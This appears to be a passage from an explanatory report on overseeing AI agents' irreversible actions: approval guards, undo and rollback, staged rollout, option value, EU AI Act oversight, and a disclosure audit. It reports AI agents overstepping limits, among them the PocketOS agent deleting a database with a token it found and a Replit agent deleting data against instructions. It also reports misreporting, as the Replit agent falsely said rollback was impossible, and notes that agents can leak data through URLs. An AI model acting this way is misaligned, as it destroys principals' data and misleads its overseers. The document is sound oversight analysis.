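The *session guard* records whether the agent has read any data. If the agent has, the guard treats every action that could send data out as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. These actions include fetching a web page, because an agent can hide data in the address it requests.

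Catching the 11 additional harmful actions took only 9 more approval requests, but all 11 catches depend on treating a web page fetch as a possible leak. When the researchers counted fetching a page as ordinary reading, coverage fell back to 18 of 29. Both rules would also interrupt people often, with a request at more than one in five actions in harmless runs. A request prevents harm only if the person refuses it, and most of Anthropic's testers failed to do so.

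### Undo can erase other people's work

A perfect restoration can itself do damage if someone else has used the system since the agent acted. As mentioned earlier, restoring a saved file can remove a colleague's later edit. Waghmare and Sufi compared this with two more careful methods, using four test files in each situation:

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole copy | Restore only if nothing else changed | Merge the versions |
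|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erases the colleague's edit | Stops and leaves the file alone | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erases the colleague's edit | Stops and leaves the file alone | Stops and leaves the file alone |

Other kinds of undo failed in similar ways. In one test, an agent created a database table and someone else then added a row to it. Deleting the table restored the database exactly to its original state but destroyed the new row. A check that only compared the database with its original state would have passed. In another test, an agent saved a change in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, and a colleague then saved another. The command to undo the last change removed the colleague's change from the project's history and left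 the agent's in place.

These small tests show that such failures happen, but not how often. The danger grows with the delay before the undo. If the agent overwrites 2,000 customer addresses and staff correct 30 addresses a day, restoring the old copy after one day erases 30 corrections, and after three months about 2,700. Merging the old copy with the corrections would save most of them, but someone would have to settle every case where the agent and a staff member changed the same record.

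The problem gets worse when several agents write to several systems. One task may change a file, a database and another company's service, and only some of these keep old versions. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes labeling every change with the number of the task that made it. If the task fails, software can find those changes and reverse them without touching what other agents did. The paper leaves open when the software should roll back and when it should let an agent repair its own partial work.

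Restoring an agent's own saved state can also make it repeat an action. If the lender's agent refunds a customer, crashes and restarts from a state saved before the refund, it has no memory of the payment and may send it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run continuously, describes research on a remedy, which is to keep a separate record of irreversible effects that the software checks before the agent repeats anything.

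### The deletions at PocketOS and Replit

On 24 April 2026, PocketOS's coding agent deleted the company's database and backups in nine seconds with a single request to Railway, which hosted both. Accounts differ on whether the data survived, mainly because they date from different times.

Crane wrote *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the deletion, when he had only a three-month-old backup and Railway couldn't tell him whether it could recover anything newer. Upsun, a competing host, writes that Railway's chief executive stepped in on Sunday evening to recover the data. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the customer was back "with all their data". Tom's Hardware also reports the recovery in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their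 data*.

The later accounts are probably right that the data was restored. Crane had quoted Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. But Abdelwahab explains that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. He doesn't say which copy the data was restored from.

Railway could reverse the deletion and PocketOS could not, but neither company knew this on Saturday. In Waghmare and Sufi's terms, the deletion belonged in R3, because recovery needed someone else's help. The uncertainty itself caused harm. Car rental companies had customers at the counter and no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day rebuilding reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. PocketOS was running on the old backup by then, so anyone who restored Friday's data presumably had to merge it with the weekend's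 changes.

The agent had used an access token it found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains, but it also let the holder delete volumes. Crane complains that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab replies that it did, but concedes that this wasn't obvious to someone creating a token.

Railway already let anyone who deleted a volume through its website reverse the deletion within 48 hours. The agent sent its request directly to Railway's programming interface, which deleted volumes immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), published on 1 May, announces that the 48-hour window now covers the programming interface too, and Abdelwahab adds that Railway now also delays the deletion of backups. Crane had alerted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour window would have left ample time to reverse the deletion.

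Soft deletion protects data only if it covers every way an agent can delete it. *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows*, from Roboflow, which makes computer vision tools, describes a 30-day window for restoring deleted items. But users can also empty the trash immediately, so a careless agent with the same permission could delete a project and then empty the trash, leaving no chance to restore it.

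In July 2025, an agent from Replit, a coding platform, deleted the software investor Jason Lemkin's production database despite instructions not to change anything. The agent then told him that Replit's rollback feature couldn't restore it. Lemkin tried the feature anyway, and it worked.

Both agents were wrong about what could be undone. The PocketOS agent later said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only a test environment. Such explanations aren't reliable evidence of why an agent acted, but the deletion did reach beyond the test environment. The lender should regularly restore a backup itself and check that the records are complete, rather than rely on its agent to judge whether a deletion is reversible.

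Researchers rarely run such tests on agents. *Always-On Agents* finds that papers describe rollback mechanisms but almost never measure how well they work. *UndoBench* (2026) attempts to measure this using 36 business workflows and 36 faults that interrupt them. It tests separately whether an agent can finish a task normally and whether it can recover when an outside system fails partway through.

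### Effects outside the system

A backup cannot undo an effect that has already reached people outside the system. Waghmare and Sufi therefore classify a disclosure as R4 even if the software can delete the message.

Payments are harder to classify as reversible or irreversible because the recipient may return the money. If a lender's AI agent pays out 200 loans of 4,000 dollars twice, the borrowers have 800,000 dollars to return. Most may send it back within a week, but some will have spent it, and a few may be impossible to reach. To compensate for the mistake, the lender has to ask for the money back, and borrowers can refuse, so it can't know in advance how much the mistake will cost. Holding the payments for a few hours while a program checks for duplicates would be much cheaper.

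Other people's reactions are even harder to reverse. Suppose a lender wrongly sends 300 customers a letter about a late fee, and 20 of them borrow the money elsewhere at high interest. The lender can cover the interest only for those who mention it, and it can't repair the credit record of someone who missed a payment on the other loan. A correction sent the next day would probably reach most customers before they had borrowed anything.

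### When the undo window closes before the harm appears

Every undo has a time limit, whether a company sets one or the storage simply fills up. For late results, what matters is whether someone notices the harm within that limit. If mistakes come to light at a constant rate, after $m$ days on average, the share that people notice within a window of $T$ days is

$$F(T)=1-e^{-T/m}.$$

For three kinds of mistaken deletion, this gives:

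| Undo window | Data in daily use ($m$ = 1 day) | Data for monthly reports ($m$ = 30 days) | Records of closed accounts ($m$ = 2 years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 86% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 30 days | Almost 100% | 63% | 4% |
| 2 years | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 63% |
| 7 years | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 97% |

Railway's 48-hour window for undoing a deletion suits a database that runs a business. It would be little help to the lender with its old records, even though the command and the undo could be the same. A "reversible" label on the lender's deletion would be correct that day but wrong four years later, when a former customer disputes a debt. A useful label would include the date the undo expires, so that a reviewer can compare it with the outcome latency.

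The lender could keep deleted records for seven more years, but it would have to pay for storage, and a thief who breaks in could steal whatever it has kept. Some deletions also have to be final, because keeping a copy of a former customer's data doesn't fulfill their request to erase it. The lender could erase those records promptly and move the others to an archive that the agent can't open.

A lender can no longer undo a loan once the money is paid out, which happens long before anyone knows who will default. It can keep part of the loan reversible by paying 1,000 dollars every six months instead of 4,000 dollars on the first day. After making 1,000 loans a month for six months, it would have paid out 6 million dollars instead of 24 million, and could stop there if too many borrowers were already late. The contract would have to allow this from the start.

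This protects only against harm that shows early. The lender pays the last instalment after 18 months, so if most defaults come later, it will already have paid out the full amount. Someone who needs a car now can't do much with a quarter of the price, and may borrow from another lender instead. The people who accept such a loan will therefore differ from the lender's usual borrowers, so their repayments are weak evidence of how ordinary loans would perform.

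## Choosing and combining the checks

No single check, including paying loans out in instalments, can protect the lender against defaults in the second year, so the lender has to combine checks. Its main choices are pre-execution review, staged rollout and a *reversibility requirement*, which lets an agent act alone only if someone can undo the action or compensate for it. (All figures about the lender and in this section's worked examples are invented.)

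| | Pre-execution review | Staged rollout | Reversibility requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What people must know in advance** | What a harmful action looks like | Which results to watch and how long they take to appear | How to undo the action, and until when |
| **What it costs** | Reviewers' time and wrongly stopped actions | Delay, and harm to the first group | Storage, holding periods, and the loss of good actions that have no undo |
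| **What it catches** | Errors that a reviewer can see in the action or the system | Unforeseen harms that are common and appear during a stage | Unforeseen harms that someone notices before the undo expires |
| **If the harm is late** | The reviewer has to predict it | The rollout widens before the harm appears | The undo expires before the harm appears |
| **If the harm is permanent** | It works if the reviewer recognises the danger | The first group suffers harm that nobody can repair | The rule blocks the action, even a good one |
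| **If the harm is late and permanent** | Only a correct prediction helps | The harm may have reached everyone before it appears | The rule works only if someone has labelled the action correctly |

A reversibility requirement can help with harm that is both late and permanent, because nobody has to foresee the harm. But it would block every letter the lender wants to post, and it would allow a deletion whose undo period expires years before anyone needs the record.

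Adding a second check helps most if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose 100 bad approval rules include 60 whose harm appears in the first year and 40 whose harm appears only in the second. A reviewer and a 12-month stage each catch 50 of the 60 and none of the 40. If the two checks missed rules independently, together they would catch 75 of the 100. But because both miss all 40 second-year rules, they catch only about 58, even if their misses among the other 60 are independent.

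### What waiting is worth

A reviewer can postpone an action instead of approving or refusing it. The economic theory of this choice goes back to *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (Henry, 1974). Someone who waits a year before building on wild land can use what they learn about the land that year to decide whether to build, which they can't do if they build today.

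Suppose an action gains 10 with a probability of 0.8 and loses 20 with a probability of 0.2. Waiting takes 1 off the gain. The average results are:

| Choice | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | $0.8\times 10-0.2\times 20$ | 4 |
| Wait, learn the truth, and act only if the action is good | $0.8\times 9$ | 7.2 |
| Wait, learn nothing, and act anyway | $0.8\times 9-0.2\times 20$ | 3.2 |
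| Act now, and undo an error at a total cost of 2 | $0.8\times 10-0.2\times 2$ | 7.6 |

Waiting helps only if evidence arrives in the meantime; otherwise, it is worse than acting now. Fisher (1997) likewise argues in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that a firm gains nothing by postponing an investment decision if it learns nothing while it waits.

Evidence is usually incomplete. If waiting reveals a share $d$ of the bad cases and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth $3.2+4d$, which is better than acting now only if $d > 0.2$.

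Undo has a similar weakness, because it helps only if someone notices the error before the undo expires. If someone notices a share $q$ of the errors in time, acting now is worth $4+3.6q$, which beats waiting for the truth only if $q$ is above 89%. For the lender's records of closed accounts, someone would notice about 4% of mistaken deletions within a 30-day undo window. With these payoffs, the window would raise the value of acting now only from 4 to about 4.1.

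Economists call the value of what someone learns by waiting the *quasi-option value*. If $B(\theta)$ is the result of acting later when the true state of the world is $\theta$, and not acting is worth 0, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max\{B(\theta),0\}\right]-\max\left\{\mathbb{E}[B(\theta)],0\right\}.$$

In the example this is $7.2-3.2=4$. It cannot be negative, because someone who decides after learning $\theta$ can always ignore it. The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more as the three conditions for this kind of value.

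Waiting can be the wrong choice even when quasi-option value is positive. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, criticise another economist for confusing quasi-option value with the net benefit of waiting. In the example, if waiting took 7 off the gain instead of 1, the information would still be worth 2.4, but waiting as a whole would also be worth only 2.4, while acting now is worth 4. Waiting is better than acting now only if it takes less than 5 off the gain. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility alone is no reason to reject an action. It lowers the benefits, which one then weighs against the costs as usual.

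The original result also concerns simple choices, such as whether to build. When people choose how much to build and the benefits don't grow in proportion, uncertainty about the future doesn't always favour delay.

### When only acting produces evidence

Fisher and Hanemann distinguish learning that can happen before acting from learning that requires acting. A biologist can study the medicinal plants in a forest without anyone cutting it down, so postponing the felling allows time to learn. But an oil company may not know whether there is enough oil under the sea floor until it drills. If the only way to learn is to act, the case for acting on a limited scale becomes stronger.

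Staged rollout is the equivalent of an exploratory well. Suppose one carries out a tenth of the action above, learns the truth from it, and then does the rest only if the action is good. The rest earns less because of the delay, so the plan is worth

$$0.8\times(1+0.9\times 9)-0.2\times 2\approx 6.9.$$

This is slightly less than the value of waiting when the truth becomes known on its own (7.2), but more than twice the value when it doesn't (3.2).

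The calculation assumes that a tenth is enough to learn everything. Fisher and Hanemann point out that the right amount depends on how quickly information grows with the scale of the action, a rate nobody can work out from theory alone. One well may be enough to show whether a field contains oil, but a lender testing an approval rule needs well over a thousand loans to detect a rise in defaults from 5% to 7%.

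### A combination for each of the lender's tasks

The lender should roll out the approval rule in stages, because only lending produces evidence of how well the rule works. Before the first stage, the credit manager should check that the lender's early indicators could detect trouble with this kind of loan.

Neither check protects against a recession in the second year, so the lender also needs a limit that doesn't depend on a forecast. For example, it could allow no more than 2,000 outstanding loans from rules whose 24-month results aren't in yet, which is about 83 new loans a month. If those rules were as bad as the one with payment-free months, they would cause 70 extra defaults and cost the lender 210,000 dollars. If half of the 2,000 borrowers defaulted, the lender would lose 3 million dollars, and it can decide beforehand whether it could survive that loss.

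Nobody can recall a letter after it is sent, but most mistakes show up within days, so it makes sense to review the template and then send a small first batch. A program can also compare the amounts in every letter with the customer's account.

The size of that batch depends on how many customers complain. Suppose 3% of 10,000 letters contain a wrong fee. A first batch of 100 then has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong letter. But if only a third of the affected customers call, the lender's chance of hearing about the error falls to 63%, and it needs a batch of about 300 to restore the 95% chance.

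The lender can increase the share who call by making it easy. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that people affected by an agent's action often have no notice of it, no reference number and no way to get it corrected. A letter explaining how the lender calculated the fee and whom to call would help the customer and give the lender earlier evidence.

Once the old records are in an archive that the agent can't open, the lender can count how often staff need one before erasing any. If staff need 8 of 40,000 records in two years, the lender has a usable estimate of what it would lose by erasing the rest, at least for records of that age. For each category, a person then checks whether another copy exists and whether any dispute is still open before approving the final erasure.

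### The costs of caution

Keeping records can also cause permanent harm. Suppose there is a 0.5% chance each year that thieves copy the archive, and that this costs the lender and its customers 50 dollars per record. Keeping a record then costs an average of 25 cents a year. If each record has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of being decisive in a dispute worth 2,000 dollars, keeping it saves an average of 20 cents a year, so erasing it is slightly better even though erasing looks irreversible.

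The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a precautionary principle under which people pay a premium to keep their options open while they gather information. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* adds that the principle must take into account irreversible harms on all sides of a problem. The word "irreversible" is also of limited use by itself. Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time passes. An applicant who waits three months for a car loan never gets those months back, and may have lost the job they needed the car for.

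*Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests asking how far a similar action taken later could still achieve similar benefits with similarly low risks. Delay may reduce the benefits or remove the opportunity entirely. If the lender's agent has to warn customers about a higher interest rate 30 days before it applies, holding the letters for three days does little damage, but holding them for five weeks in a review queue leaves customers no time to switch lenders before the increase.

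Reviewers may well be too cautious because they see the results of what they approve but not of what they refuse. A credit manager who approves a bad rule will eventually face the defaults, with their name on the approval. If the manager refuses a good rule, nobody sees the profits it would have made or the people who would have got a loan.

Better software can reduce the delays that reviews cause. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) recommends tracking which of an agent's planned actions depend on each other, so that when a reviewer holds one action, the software suspends only those that need its result. If a clerk holds one letter to check a customer's late fee, the other 9,999 can still go out, unless the clerk suspects an error in the template.

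Even strict rules about single actions can miss an agent that lowers the cut-off by one point a week for two years, so the lender should also limit totals. It could require a full review whenever the cut-off is ten points away from the last value that a person examined closely, however many steps that took. The agent would reach that limit in week ten. The cap of 2,000 unproven loans also limits a total, as long as it covers all versions of the rule together.

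### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

If the lender operated in the European Union, it would not be entirely free to choose among these checks. The EU AI Act imposes most of its duties on high-risk systems. Nannini and colleagues list creditworthiness assessments as high-risk, which would cover the lender's approval rule. Letters to customers are high-risk only if they form part of credit decisions. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act, but not necessarily as high-risk ones.

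*Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system. Among other things, the overseer must be able to interpret the system's output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to stop the system safely.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

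Nannini and colleagues, who wrote in April 2026 and still expected the earlier date, examine what Article 14 means for agents. Oversight can happen after an action, during it, or continuously. For irreversible actions, such as emails to outsiders, payments and changes to a live database, they argue that a review afterwards may not be enough, in which case a person must be able to intervene in real time. They mention confirmation prompts before high-impact actions, undo where technically possible, and user-adjustable limits on the agent's autonomy.

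This reading applies only if the provider's own risk assessment finds that the irreversibility leaves an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, so it does not ban all unsupervised irreversible actions. Article 14 requires measures that are "appropriate and proportionate", so an AI system could send a trivial letter without anyone's approval, though stricter rules apply to systems that identify people biometrically. Nannini and colleagues also want providers to document the consequences of *not* performing an action, including how urgent the action is, so that a reviewer can weigh the harm a delay could cause.

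They insist that the controls sit outside the AI model, because the model might not follow an instruction not to delete files. An agent that summarises emails, for example, should have permission to read them but not to send or delete any.

How well this would work depends on whether the action can still be stopped. A commenter under *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, on a European Commission discussion site, notes that Article 14 assumes the overseer can still intervene in time. Most software can show that someone overrode a decision, but far less can show that the decision was still reversible then. For example, the lender's log might record that a clerk cancelled a letter at 3 p.m. without recording that the post had left at noon.

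Late harm is a harder problem for this kind of law. An overseer can use a stop button to prevent the next bad loan, but no power in Article 14 lets them know in month one which loans will default in month 20. Nannini and colleagues cite a legal analysis in which Fink warns that overseers could become a "liability sponge", taking the blame for failures they could not realistically have prevented. A credit manager who has to approve a new rule without any results would be in that position. Gardhouse and colleagues consider the Act's approach to oversight ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people.

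### What developers publish about their controls

A lender that buys an agent needs to know which of these controls it has. *When Agents Act Unwatched* looked for such information in 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks:

| Control | Clearly visible | Partly visible | Unclear | Absent |
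|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traces of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| A checkpoint before consequential actions | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| A validator independent of the agent | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |
| Recovery after a wrong action | 2 | 38 | 20 | 2 |
| A way for affected people to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 31 | 3 |

(Three of the rows add up to 62 because the control was not applicable in one document.)

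The audit counted a human checkpoint as clear only if the document showed when the pause happens and for which actions, so a general statement that a human is "in the loop" did not qualify. The audit also did not count retrying a failed task as recovery, since a retry may leave the first error in place or make it worse.

These figures measure what an outsider can see, and the paper says they don't show how common or effective the controls are in practice. A company may have good checkpoints that it never describes, and many of the research papers were about something else. The sample also over-represents documents that describe an agent's software in detail. One person did most of the coding, and the paper reports no independent check of it. On a more generous reading that counts the many "partly visible" entries, 46 of the 63 documents at least mention some kind of checkpoint.

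Still, the gap between 37 and 2 is too large to come from a few doubtful classifications, and it appears in both the research papers and the other documents. Traces help engineers find out afterwards what went wrong, but they don't stop a letter from going out or restore a record, and they can't show which loans will default.

Other evidence suggests that developers publish little about safety. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a survey of 30 agent products cited by Nannini and colleagues, found that fewer than 20% of developers disclosed formal safety policies and fewer than 10% reported safety evaluations by outsiders.

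The lender would therefore have to ask its supplier which actions halt for approval, what the reviewer sees, who can undo each action and until when. It can also test the answers. For example, a clerk could have the agent delete a dummy customer's file on Monday and try to restore it on Friday. The lender would learn more about the agent's undo function from this test than from most of the 63 documents.
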